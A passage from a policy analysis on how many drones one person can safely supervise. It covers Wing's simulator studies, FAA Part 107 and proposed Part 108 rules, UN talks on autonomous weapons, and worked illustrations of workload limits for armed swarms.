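The logarithm describes the work of scanning a display, but work on individual drones grows in proportion to their number. If each drone needed 20 seconds of attention every 20 minutes, 25 drones would take up 42% of the operator's time and 80 would take up 133%. Wing's pilots had no such work in the simulator, because no drone broke down and the researchers left out the rarely used command that orders a drone to land at once.

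The pilots spent little time looking at the drone display. With 76 drones in the air, 19% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) fell on Wing's delivery display, compared with 25% and 21% in the two conditions with fewer drones. More than half fell on the map of crewed aircraft, which looked much the same however many drones were flying.

### Whether the results "debunk" the older theory

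The Wing report claims its results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make a pilot perform worse. It traces that theory to early-2010s research on ground robots, but the fan-out formula dates from 2003, and researchers were testing people with simulated drones and missiles around the same time.

The formula also allows for extra vehicles that cause no harm. A drone that completes its delivery without help has a very long neglect time and hardly any interaction time, so the formula would predict that one person can supervise a great many such drones. Wing's results fit that prediction well and contradict the cruder idea that the number of drones alone determines workload.

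Even the evidence against that idea is limited. Six pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and all of them supervised the larger fleet in their second session. Practice may have hidden some of the extra work, as it apparently did with the weather updates. The pilots touched the controls and reference materials 22% less often in the second session, partly because they had stopped looking up the procedures.

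Wing supplied the pilots, the simulator and the training site, and its staff triggered the aircraft encounters. The funding came through a university association, and the paper acknowledges NASA, so this was not simply a company study. But Wing would benefit from looser limits, and repeating the study with another company's drones would be useful.

The choice of conditions matters more, because Adams and colleagues designed this first phase as a baseline, using factors they expected to have little or no effect. Finding little effect showed that the baseline was sound. They planned a second phase to vary factors that might cause trouble, such as the size of the area, the variety of its terrain and the density of the drones. The second phase's results don't seem to be public yet.

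Pausing was also unusually simple. It took the same single decision for 25 drones as for 90, and it left the fleet in a fairly safe state. An armed swarm may have no equivalent. Stopping new launches does not stop a drone that is already approaching a target, and the operator may have to decide about each such drone separately.

The study is still a serious objection to a low fixed limit for delivery drones like Wing's, such as ten per pilot. Adams also sees the swarm exercise as useful evidence for aviation regulators, although she told Oregon State University that it was "not a final solution".

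Neither study asked a person to judge real targets. Wing's pilots had no targets to judge, and in the swarm exercise, printed square codes stood in for hostile fighters, civilians and bombs. When a drone's camera read a code, the software looked up its meaning and put its symbol on the commander's map, so the commander never had to decide whether a figure was holding a rifle or a shovel. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the connection kept dropping. The researchers expect that even a few video feeds would raise the commander's workload, but they did not measure by how much.

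## Civil aviation rules on drones per pilot

American law already limits each person to flying one drone at a time under Part 107, the federal regulations for most commercial flights by small drones. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted that limit in 2016. For drones that fly out of sight, it now proposes a limit based on how many aircraft a company's staff can safely manage with the system they use.

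### One pilot, one drone

Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* reproduces the rule and the FAA's explanations of it. Section 107.35 bars anyone from working the controls, commanding the flight or serving as visual observer (a colleague who helps the pilot keep watch) "in the operation of more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time". Under FAA guidance, automation does not entitle a person to operate a second drone, so the same limit applies even when the drone flies itself.

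An inspector can check compliance by counting, but the rule's original wording left some doubt about what to count. It used the word "operate", which the FAA realized people might take to mean that a company could have only one drone in the air. In 2020, the FAA changed the wording to make clear that a company may fly several drones at once if each has its own pilot. Three pilots may therefore fly at most three drones at once.

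The FAA set the limit mainly to keep crews from dividing their attention among several drones. Part 107 crews have to watch both the drone and the sky around it to avoid other aircraft, and each additional drone would leave less attention for each one.

That argument is strong for people who look at the sky, since nobody can watch two drones on opposite sides of a field at once, but weaker for people who follow the airspace on a screen, as Wing's pilots do.

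The FAA also considered systems that let a pilot command several drones as one. It accepted that they might ease the attention problem, but worried that if one drone lost its radio link, the whole system might break down and leave the pilot without control of several aircraft. Some companies and trade groups, including Aerial Services and MAPPS, wanted the FAA to allow swarms if each drone had rigid automatic procedures for a lost signal.

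The FAA wanted evidence that such measures worked, but none of the more than 4,500 comments on its draft rule included data showing that the technology was safe or mature. The agency concluded that very little data existed. Some companies may have had results they kept private, but the FAA could hardly base a general rule on results it had not seen.

A ban also makes the missing data harder to collect. The University of Illinois asked for a research exception, and other commenters wanted a way to test the technology and eventually use it. The FAA responded by making the limit waivable.

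### Waivers for more than one drone

A company that wants one pilot to fly several drones has to show that it can do so safely under the terms of a waiver, which is permission to depart from a rule under stated conditions. The FAA decides on waivers case by case, and in 2016 it planned to use what it learned from these flights in later rules.

Amazon had proposed almost the same test, but wanted the rule itself to allow several drones per operator "when demonstrated that this can be done safely". The FAA kept the ban and put the test in the waiver process, so each company has to show that its own operation is safe.

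Drone light shows need these waivers, according to Rupprecht Law. A show can involve hundreds of drones, but they typically follow one script over a site the organizers control. A waiver for a show is therefore poor evidence of how many separate missions one pilot could supervise.

Waivers for security drones bear more directly on how many drones one person can supervise. Asylon, a security company, obtained such a waiver, and a 2026 waiver covered six Sunflower Labs drones in the air at once. The 2026 waiver applies to a particular system under particular conditions, so it doesn't establish that one person can manage six drones from another manufacturer. It also doesn't show that a seventh would be unsafe, since a company may ask only for the number it needs.

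In April 2026, the FAA described another route, which Congress created in Section 927 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) explains that the agency can waive any regulation under it for certain drone flights, and that applicants don't have to show a public benefit. An operation might qualify because it would barely affect the public, because it is rare but valuable, as in disaster relief, or because it uses new technology. Meeting one of the FAA's criteria appears to be enough.

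On paper, the new route lets more kinds of operation apply for a higher ratio of drones to pilots without lowering the safety standard. Flights under a waiver must still not adversely affect safety, or must be as safe as flights under the rule.

### A flight coordinator in place of the pilot

Waivers let companies try higher ratios, but in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, the trade association AUVSI complains that a patchwork of waivers and exemptions has limited how far drone operations can grow. In August 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed general rules, known as Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). They would cover package delivery, farming, aerial surveys and several other uses.

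The proposal was not yet law when AVweb reported on it in 2026. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July, and the FAA had until 7 December to issue it. The final rule may differ from the proposal.

Part 108 would not require a pilot. DroneXL (2025), a drone news site, quotes the FAA's explanation that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease" as drones become more autonomous. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs instead, neither of which would require a pilot certificate. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training. A flight coordinator would oversee the drones directly and intervene when necessary.

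This arrangement also moves authority away from the person watching the drones. Under Part 107, the pilot is directly responsible for the flight and has the final say over it. Pilot Institute, a training company, quotes the FAA describing the Part 108 operations supervisor in nearly the same words. A coordinator with too many drones may therefore have to persuade the supervisor to reduce the number. The supervisor can more easily call in more staff, but works for the company that has to pay them.

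According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems and would not fly the drones. This is supervisory control, in the terms used for the earlier experiments. *Part 108*, by the aerial survey company Woolpert, says a simplified interface is meant to reduce the coordinator's mental load.

Industry groups objected that the proposal would effectively rule out manual control. Manual control might let a person save a drone when its software can't handle a situation. But a coordinator who spends two minutes flying one drone in a fleet of twenty by hand isn't supervising the other nineteen. This is safe only if those drones can fly safely unsupervised for two minutes or a colleague takes them over.

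### What would limit the coordinator

Section 108.210(b) of the proposal limits the number of drones per coordinator. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes this limit as a ban on assigning coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Standards approved by the FAA would determine how many that is. Nilsson gives no fixed number that would apply to everyone.

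The FAA fact sheet adds that the agency would evaluate, case by case, proposals to fly multiple drones. Together, the two accounts suggest that a company would propose a number of drones per pilot for its own system and the FAA would judge whether that number was justified.

The requirement to plan for emergencies could be the most important part of this standard. Suppose each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every 20 minutes in routine flight, so one coordinator could in theory supervise 40. Then a storm closes the area, and the coordinator has two minutes to choose a new landing place for every drone. If each choice takes 30 seconds, only four drones will have a landing place in time.

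If the software can choose safe landing places for the whole fleet after a single command, the storm no longer limits the coordinator to four drones, although a failure of that software might. A limit based on routine workload would not account for this difference, and a fixed limit of four would give a company no reason to build the better system.

Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts found the FAA proposal's distinctions about oversight inconsistent, although the proposal would let one supervisor oversee a highly automated fleet in some situations. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* points out that the FAA repeatedly promises "scalable" operations without defining the word, and asks whether it means fifty drones at once.

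Part 108 would also cap the total number of drones some companies may fly, rather than the number each person may supervise. In Nilsson's summary, the caps range from one to 100 aircraft depending on the type of permit, and one type has no cap. According to the FAA, fleet size also helps determine whether a company needs a permit or an operating certificate. Certificates are for riskier operations and bring closer oversight, including a requirement for a formal safety management system.

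A cap on fleet size can't replace a limit on drones per coordinator. A company with a hundred drones in the air and five coordinators has a ratio of 1:20. If one coordinator leaves and the others take over the drones, the ratio becomes 1:25, but the fleet stays the same size.

| | Part 107 | Part 107 waiver | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones per person | One | The number the waiver allows | As many as the coordinator can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions |
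| Who decides | The FAA, for all pilots | The FAA, for each applicant | The company assigns the drones; the FAA approves the standards |
| Who has final authority over safety | The pilot | The pilot | The operations supervisor |

The one-drone limit would remain for flights under Part 107, which the new rules would not cover. Pilots flying under Part 107 would still need a waiver to operate more than one drone at a time.

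### Why companies want higher ratios

Higher ratios save money. If a pilot costs $60 an hour, for example, the pilot's time costs $60 per drone-hour at 1:1, $10 at 1:6, $5 at 1:12 and $2.50 at 1:24. Moving from one drone to six saves $50 per drone-hour, while doubling from 12 to 24 saves only $2.50.

The commercial case for moving beyond 1:1 is much stronger than the case for raising an already high ratio. A regulator could require a wide safety margin at high ratios without adding much to the cost of each flight. But the small savings add up for a large company. With a thousand drones in the air, saving $2.50 per drone each hour comes to $2,500 an hour, so the company would still have a financial reason to go beyond 1:12.

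Companies also made arguments besides cost in 2016. Construction and engineering firms told the FAA that several drones could finish a complex job over a building site without longer flights or extra battery charging. Boeing argued that automation already allowed groups of drones to operate safely. Amazon objected that the FAA had assumed drones need constant manual control.

Drone companies also prefer standards that leave them free to choose their technology. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reports that at FAA listening sessions in January 2026, some people from the industry warned that prescriptive requirements would hold back development. The document concerned ways for aircraft to detect one another, but the same argument applies to a fixed ratio of drones to pilots. A maximum of ten drones would give a company little reason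 to build a system that lets one person safely supervise twenty.

DLA Piper reports that industry associations asked the FAA to recognize the safety records of companies that already fly drones out of sight under Part 107 waivers. The proposal would stop new waivers of this kind, and the associations complained that it gives current holders no clear way to move to Part 108. A good record should count as evidence if the company keeps the same system and the same number of drones per coordinator. It is much weaker evidence for a higher number, because the company has never tested its coordinators with the extra drones.

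### The safety arguments

Safety is another reason to replace a fixed number, because a limit that applies to every system can be too high for some. If the law allowed ten drones per person, a company with poor displays could assign ten, far more than operators could handle with the first display that Porat and colleagues tested. Limits based on a test of each system could be lower for systems with poor displays and higher for those whose software does more.

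The difficulty is deciding what the test should measure. Nobody has found a workload score above which operators of every system become unsafe, and Wing's pilots missed weather updates while their workload was low. A useful test would therefore check whether coordinators notice and deal with problems in time, including several at once. It would also have to use ordinary staff on ordinary shifts, because a company that tested only its best coordinators for an hour in calm weather could justify a number that its other staff couldn't manage.

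In 2020, the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) strongly supported keeping the limit of one drone per Part 107 pilot. The reporter Jack Daleo writes that ALPA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, and others feared that Part 108 would increase the risk to crewed aircraft.

The Teamsters union took a harder line on the 2016 rule and wanted to keep the one-drone limit until there was "technological certainty" that automated deliveries would not put workers or the public at risk. No aircraft could meet that test, even one with its own pilot. A more reasonable standard would require a system with several drones per person to be at least as safe as one pilot with one drone.

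Not every drone company welcomed the coordinator either. DroneUp "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot from the rules because, it says, the new job falls short of established aviation standards. At minimum, it wants a different title and more comprehensive training. These are fair concerns, but requiring a pilot certificate wouldn't settle how many drones one person can supervise. The ScanEagle experiment showed that a qualified pilot can still have too many.

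The question of how many drones one person should supervise may also have received less attention than other issues. The FAA counted about 3,100 comments on the proposal, and more than half discussed right of way between aircraft. When it reopened the comment period in January 2026, it accepted comments only on right of way and on the devices that make aircraft visible to one another, not on the limit for coordinators.

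Part 108 could at least produce some of the evidence that the FAA lacked in 2016. According to the FAA fact sheet, companies would have to record when each flight took place, how long it lasted and which staff they assigned to it. They would also have to report losses of control or communication and unplanned landings. Investigators could match these reports to the flight records to work out how many drones a coordinator had in the air when something went wrong, and whether problems were more common when coordinators supervised more drones.

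The comparison could make high ratios look safer than they are, because companies will probably use their highest ratios on their easiest routes. The records would also leave out cases where a coordinator overlooked a warning and nothing went wrong. To find those cases, the FAA would have to require tests with staged failures or make companies record what the coordinator saw and did.

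## How a workload limit for armed swarms could be written

A rule for armed swarms could follow the FAA's proposal for civil drones and base the number of drones per operator on what operators can safely manage with a given system. But the operator of an armed swarm may also have to judge whether it is lawful to attack each target the drones flag, which delivery pilots never do. A swarm can flag targets faster than one person can judge them, leaving the operator to either delay decisions or approve attacks without proper thought. A workload limit would aim to prevent this.

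### What existing rules require

No international rule limits how many drones one operator may control or how heavy the operator's workload may be. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs armed conflict, requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military gain, and to take precautions. These duties are the same whether an operator controls one drone or fifty, but IHL doesn't specify how much time an operator must have to make these judgements.

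In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for limits on how long autonomous weapons operate, over what area and at what scale. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to switch them off in time. A UN group of government experts has worked on similar measures under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the group had concluded by 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators adequately.

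The closest thing to a workload limit is a clause in the *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Under that draft, states should restrict "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously", along with target types, duration and area. They should also provide understandable interfaces and try to prevent automation bias.

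A cap on autonomous engagements limits how many attacks a weapon may carry out on its own, but it does not limit how many decisions one operator has to make. If each of 100 drones could carry out two attacks on its own, one person might be in charge of 200 attacks without having judged any of them individually.

States disagreed even about that clause. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty gave to the group on 1 September, urged states to keep the restriction on the number of engagements. The chair's revised wording left it out. The ICRC joined Portugal, Ireland and Egypt in asking for it to be restored, according to an automatic transcript of the debate, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The ICRC's delegate also pointed out that the measures on human control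 "don't prescribe specific thresholds", such as a maximum area or time. States were far from agreeing on a numerical limit, since they could not agree even to mention the number of engagements.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the report required control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law. The agreed elements he listed did not include a ratio of drones to operators or a workload limit. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* calls the text non-binding and reports that Washington sought flexibility over human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls it "significantly watered down",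 and Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute.

The CCW's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference did not give them a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of these three could also block a workload limit. Supporters could try the UN General Assembly, where 163 states supported a committee resolution calling for negotiations, by the ICRC's count, but a treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

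US policy also doesn't say how many weapons one operator may supervise. Sari (2026) quotes the definition in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, under which an autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2023 version of the directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and interfaces that trained operators can readily understand.

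### An illustration with nine drones

This example uses invented figures to show how a limit could be calculated. One operator supervises several armed drones under management by consent, which means no drone fires until the operator approves. On average, each drone proposes a target every ten minutes, and the operator takes 45 seconds to judge each proposal. Each drone therefore takes up 45 of every 600 seconds, or 7.5% of the operator's time.

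Suppose the rule caps utilization at 70%, the threshold that the Navy missile experiments supported. The number of drones, *N*, must then satisfy

$$N \leq \frac{0.70 \times 600}{45} = 9.3$$

so the operator may have nine. The simple queueing model from the simulator evidence gives an idea of how long the proposals would wait:

| Drones | Share of time spent judging | Average wait before judgement starts | Proposals that wait over two minutes |
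|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | 27 s | 7% |
| 7 | 52.5% | 50 s | 15% |
| 9 | 67.5% | 93 s | 28% |
| 10 | 75% | 135 s | 39% |
| 12 | 90% | 405 s | 69% |

Going from nine drones to twelve increases the work by a third but more than quadruples the average wait. With fourteen, proposals arrive faster than the operator can judge them, so the backlog keeps growing. These waits assume that judgement times vary widely, with many short ones and a few very long ones. If every judgement took exactly 45 seconds, the average waits would be half as long.

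Long waits matter because a target's status can change. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before an attack. If a drone proposes the bus as a target while the soldiers are on board and the operator reaches the proposal seven minutes later, the soldiers may have gone. A safe system would cancel old proposals or make the drone look again, so that the operator has fresh information.

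The ICRC wants to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because these are less likely to turn out to be civilian when the weapon strikes. This restriction might also reduce the operator's workload, since an operator can usually judge a tank faster than a bus.

The same calculation allows a much larger swarm if its drones rarely propose targets. A hundred drones that each proposed one every three hours would produce about 33 proposals an hour and keep the operator busy 42% of the time, with an average wait of 32 seconds. At that rate per drone, the 70% cap would allow 168 drones.

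But drones that search the same area tend to find targets at about the same time. If twenty of the hundred came upon a convoy and each proposed a target, the last proposal would wait more than 14 minutes for the operator, even if the operator had been idle beforehand. A rule for swarms therefore needs a limit for short busy periods as well as for the hourly average.

The calculation also leaves out all the operator's work besides judging targets, including watching the map and dealing with lost links. Nine is the most drones this rule could allow under these assumptions, and a real test might well justify a lower limit.

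### Four things a rule could cap

With the numbers from the illustration, four possible rules might look like this:

| What the rule caps | Possible wording | How an inspector would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per operator | An operator may supervise at most nine armed drones | Count the drones linked to each control station and compare them with the staff roster |
| Engagement decisions per hour | An operator may judge at most 56 proposed attacks an hour | Read a log that records every proposal, approval and refusal with its time |
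| Time per decision | The system may accept an approval only after the operator has viewed the target for 30 seconds | Test the software, then check the log |
| Workload | Operators must pass a test with the full swarm, and required tasks may fill at most 70% of their time in use | Watch the test and compare its results with activity logs from real missions |

A cap on vehicles protects the operator's ability to keep track of each drone and recall it when something goes wrong. It's as easy to check as the civil one-drone rule. But in the illustration, a cap of nine would ban the quiet swarm of a hundred. It would also allow nine drones that each proposed a target every two minutes, even though judging those proposals would take more than three times as many hours as the operator has.

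Armed forces could get around a cap on drones per operator by putting more missiles on each drone. They could also seat extra people at the controls while one colleague makes all the decisions. A rule could require each operator to make the decisions for their own drones, but then a team couldn't pass a drone to whoever has time for it.

Counting engagement decisions comes closer to measuring the work that matters most in an armed swarm. The cap of 56 an hour follows from the 70% limit, because 56 judgements of 45 seconds fill 42 minutes. Over a full hour, the cap leaves enough time for each decision, however many drones produce the proposals, but all 56 could arrive in the first ten minutes, which would leave less than 11 seconds for each. A limit of nine in any ten minutes would prevent this, but the swarm would miss some targets when many appear at once.

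The rule would have to count refusals as well as approvals, since refusing a proposal takes as much thought as approving one. If it counted only approvals, an operator could turn down fifty bad proposals without any of that work counting toward the limit.

The obvious way to evade this cap is to count the approval of several targets as one decision, such as a single click to attack "all vehicles in the valley." The UN experts dealt with a related problem when they defined autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the system picks its own targets.

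Drafters could use the same distinction to decide what counts as one engagement decision. Approving an attack on a formation the operator has examined could count as one decision, while approving a category of targets would not count as a decision about any particular target. Large formations would still be a problem, because one truck in a group of twelve might be an ambulance. The rule could allow more time for larger groups or cap the number of targets in a group.

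A minimum time per decision protects against reflexive approval. The software could keep the approve button locked for the first 30 seconds after the operator opens a proposal. The operator would still need to be able to refuse a target or call off an attack immediately. The lock would be easy to test, but the operator could get around it by opening five proposals at once so that their timers run together, or by looking at something else until the button unlocks. The software can prevent the first by running one timer at a time, but it can't make the operator consider the proposal.

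Singapore's delegate said during the UN debate that incoming threats may reach an air defence system within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. A 30-second lock would make such a system useless, so the rule would need an exception. Limiting the exception to incoming missiles, drones and similar threats would be safer than extending it to attacks that a commander considers urgent, because almost any attack could be called urgent.

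A workload limit could be based on tests of the operator's whole job. Examiners could break radio links, send messages and make several drones propose targets at once. They could also plant wrong targets, such as an ambulance among military trucks, and increase the rate of proposals until operators began to approve the wrong ones. The permitted rate would be somewhat below that rate. This would link the limit to mistakes about targets, which neither of Adams's studies with large fleets measured.

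Manufacturers could game the test with easy scenarios and exceptional operators. In the illustration, cutting the measured judgement time from 45 seconds to 30 raises the permitted fleet from nine drones to fourteen, so a company would benefit from targets that are unusually easy to recognize. A shared set of demanding scenarios would make this harder. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) presented delegates at workshops with realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons in land, sea and air warfare (UNODA, 2026). UNIDIR designed the scenarios for legal analysis, but examiners could turn them into workload tests by adding timings, failures and planted errors.

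Measuring workload during real missions would show whether the test was realistic, but the measurements could be manipulated. A force could exclude watching the map from what its activity logs count as "busy", and operators may hesitate to rate their workload as high if that means giving up drones mid-mission. Body sensors are harder to manipulate, but in the swarm exercise at Fort Campbell their estimates bore almost no relation to the commanders' ratings. Activity logs and ratings could help a force notice trouble, but they are too weak to be the only legal test.

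The most defensible rule would probably combine a test of each system with a cap on how many decisions an operator makes in any ten minutes. The test would show whether operators can do the whole job, and the cap would protect them if a real mission produced more targets than the examiners expected. A minimum time is a useful backup. A cap on the number of drones would mainly make sense when each drone needs individual attention.

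The numbers could vary by mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules in which the mission, the place and the way a weapon performs its tasks determine how much human control the law requires. At the first level of their five-level scale, a person selects the targets and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.

Workload limits could likewise vary with the setting. For instance, one operator might be allowed to judge up to nine proposals in ten minutes when a swarm attacks warships on the open sea, but only three when it operates in a town. The drafters would have to define "town" carefully, because commanders would otherwise have a reason to describe every mission as taking place in open country.

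### Why a requirement for human approval isn't enough

The strongest reason for a limit is that a requirement for human approval can become a formality as a swarm grows. With thirty drones in the illustration, the operator would receive 180 proposals an hour and, without taking a break, have 20 seconds for each. A person would still have approved every attack, so a simple approval rule would treat that operator the same as one who had studied each target for several minutes.

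A limit would also make commanders answerable for assigning an operator too many drones, and would give the operator a recognized reason to refuse more. Panama's delegate argued that human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible when an autonomous weapon breaks the law. But if the only human check is an operator with 20 seconds per target, that operator may be blamed for a workload that someone else chose.

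A specific limit would be harder to explain away than the measures in the UN drafts. Bangladesh's delegate worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "include inter alia" would turn essential safeguards into options. A commander can argue that almost any operation had a restricted duration and area, but would find it harder to argue that 180 decisions an hour were within a limit of 56.

Some states would object that a limit on the operator's workload wrongly assumes human judgement must be exercised by supervising the weapon. Israel's delegate said people may exercise judgement through system design, mission planning and the decision to activate a weapon, without supervising it continuously. The ICRC partly agrees. Its delegate told the meeting that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

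This objection has some merit. If a commander has studied a warship for two hours and sends ten drones to attack it, an operator who watches them fly there may have little left to judge. Limits on the target, area and duration would do more good there than a limit on decisions. The commander's preparation is much less useful when the drones search a town for six hours and choose targets from what they find. Someone then has to judge the targets as they appear, and a workload limit would apply to that person.

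### Other objections

Any numerical limit will go out of date. Better displays may let an operator judge targets more quickly, and a limit based on a 2026 display could hold back a safer system in 2036. Drafters can therefore put the duty and the test method in the main text and the numbers in an annex that states review regularly. The technical annex to the CCW's amended protocol on mines is a precedent. It requires that no more than 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and engineers can choose how to meet that standard.

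Reviews could also weaken a limit if states raised the number of drones allowed per operator whenever a manufacturer promised better software. The annex should therefore require test results from ordinary operators before any increase.

Lawyers might also count a swarm as one system. In the GGE on LAWS draft, an autonomous weapon system can combine "one or more weapons" with other components, so a hundred linked drones could plausibly qualify as one. A rule that allowed nine systems per operator might then allow 900 drones. The simplest answer is to count decisions instead of systems, because the operator has the same number of targets to judge however the swarm is classified.

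A rule that does count vehicles could treat a group as one vehicle only while its members respond to a single command. The commanders at Fort Campbell found the work hardest when they had to choose vehicles individually. A test could therefore disable several members of a swarm and check whether the operator can deal with them while still supervising the rest. If not, the swarm would be too large to count as one vehicle.

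Workload also varies from person to person and from hour to hour. Suppose the operator in the illustration gets tired and takes 60 seconds per judgement instead of 45. The nine drones then take up 90% of the operator's time, and the average wait rises from a minute and a half to nine minutes. This is a good reason not to base a limit on average performance at the start of a shift. If the drafters assume 60 seconds, the 70% cap allows seven drones.

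Even seven drones will be too many for some people on some nights, so the rule should protect operators from punishment for recalling drones or passing them to a colleague.

Other countries would find it hard to verify compliance with a workload limit. A satellite can photograph drones on a runway but not the proposals on an operator's screen, and no army is likely to show its targeting logs to an enemy. An opponent who suspects cheating may ignore the limit too. The difficulty of verification is probably the most serious practical weakness of a workload limit. A vehicle cap shares most of this weakness, because counting drones from outside doesn't reveal how many people control them.

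A rule can affect how an armed force trains its operators and investigates its mistakes even if outsiders can't monitor compliance in real time. The December draft would already require states to have internal mechanisms for investigating possible violations of IHL. If the system kept a log that nobody in the unit could alter, an investigator could establish, for example, that an operator had approved eleven attacks in the three minutes before a strike on a clinic. Allies could also compare test results before operating together. Türkiye's delegate insisted that the UN report should not require states to share source code or training data, but decision logs and test results would reveal neither.

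These measures would help most in armed forces that want to follow the law but whose commanders are under pressure to stretch it. They would not stop a government determined to cheat.

A low workload doesn't guarantee good performance either, as the missed weather updates at Wing showed. An operator with five minutes per target may still trust the computer's label without looking at the picture, so a workload limit can't replace training and measures against automation bias. The test with planted wrong targets should be a condition for using the system at all, because reducing the number of drones won't help if operators approve the ambulance even when they have plenty of time.

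### The incentive to remove the operator

A limit on how many drones each operator may supervise can make unsupervised drones more attractive. In the illustration, a force with a hundred busy drones would need twelve operators to stay within the limit of nine drones each. If it changed the software so that the drones attacked without human approval, it would need no operators to judge targets. It would save twelve salaries and still comply with the limit, because no operator would be supervising more than nine drones.

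The other caps have the same loophole. If drones attack without approval, there are no decisions to count and no waiting period to enforce, and an operator who only watches the map would score very well on a workload test. Management by exception, in which drones attack unless the operator vetoes it, creates a less obvious loophole, because a force can claim that a person supervises every attack even when the veto period is too short for proper judgement.

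The rule must therefore require supervision before it limits the workload. For example, it could forbid any drone in a swarm to attack until a qualified operator has judged the target and approved the attack. It could then forbid any operator to judge more than nine proposed attacks in any ten minutes. A proposed attack that the operator doesn't reach in time would lapse.

The same requirement has to cover drones that lose their radio link. If a drone may attack by itself whenever it can't reach its operator, jamming turns a supervised swarm into an unsupervised one. A commander who wanted fewer restrictions could get the same result by sending the swarm beyond radio range. A drone without a link would have to hold fire and return or land by default.

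Several states would resist such a requirement. Türkiye's delegate said for the record that the September text should not be read as demanding constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a general duty to approve every attack has little chance of being adopted there in the next two years.

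A weaker version would allow some unsupervised attacks but restrict them so tightly that a force would gain very little by removing the operator. The disputed clause on the number of engagements could help set that restriction. For example, a swarm might be allowed two attacks without individual approval, only against objects that are military by nature and only within a small area for one hour. Any further attack would need an operator, who would be subject to the workload limit. The cap would have to cover the whole swarm, because a limit of two per drone would allow a swarm of 100 drones to make 200 unsupervised attacks.

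## Whether military demand for fewer operators would erode a limit

No armed force is bound by a workload limit for drone operators yet, so nobody has seen whether military demand would weaken one. But armed forces have spent twenty years trying to have each person supervise more drones, and their attempts suggest where a limit would come under pressure. The US Air Force wanted one pilot to fly several armed drones and made little lasting progress. Newer swarm systems are supposed to allow much higher numbers, largely because the operator decides less about each drone.

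### Why armed forces want fewer operators

A drone that patrols day and night needs several shifts of pilots. In a briefing on its drone plans, the U.S. Air Force (2009) calculated that 50 continuous Reaper patrols would take 570 pilots, with ten for each patrol and 70 more to fly aircraft to and from the patrol areas. In 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*, the head of Air Force training, Lt. Gen. Steven Kwast, said it took ten people to fly one unmanned aircraft, compared with a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in squadrons whose aircraft had pilots on board. "It's too expensive in manpower," he said. In 2020, the congressional auditor GAO reported in *Unmanned Aerial Systems* that the Air Force had missed its staffing goals for drone pilots and for sensor operators, who work the cameras.

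Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold its front line.

Armed forces can also buy cheap drones faster than they can train people to fly them. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses in large numbers, costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile with a similar range can cost over $1 million, according to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*. At those prices, a military could buy at least twenty Shaheds for the cost of one missile. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that NATO countries can't assume they will have enough people or training capacity to give every drone its own operator when they use drones in large numbers. Drones need new software, sensors or radios every six to twelve weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures, and each update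 can require more training.

Jamming adds to the pressure to weaken a limit. A drone that depends on a constant radio link is useless when the enemy jams that link, so developers build drones that can navigate by themselves. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes cargo drones that fly to the front in groups without GPS. Their operator has little to do for most of the flight, so a commander will want to give that person another drone.

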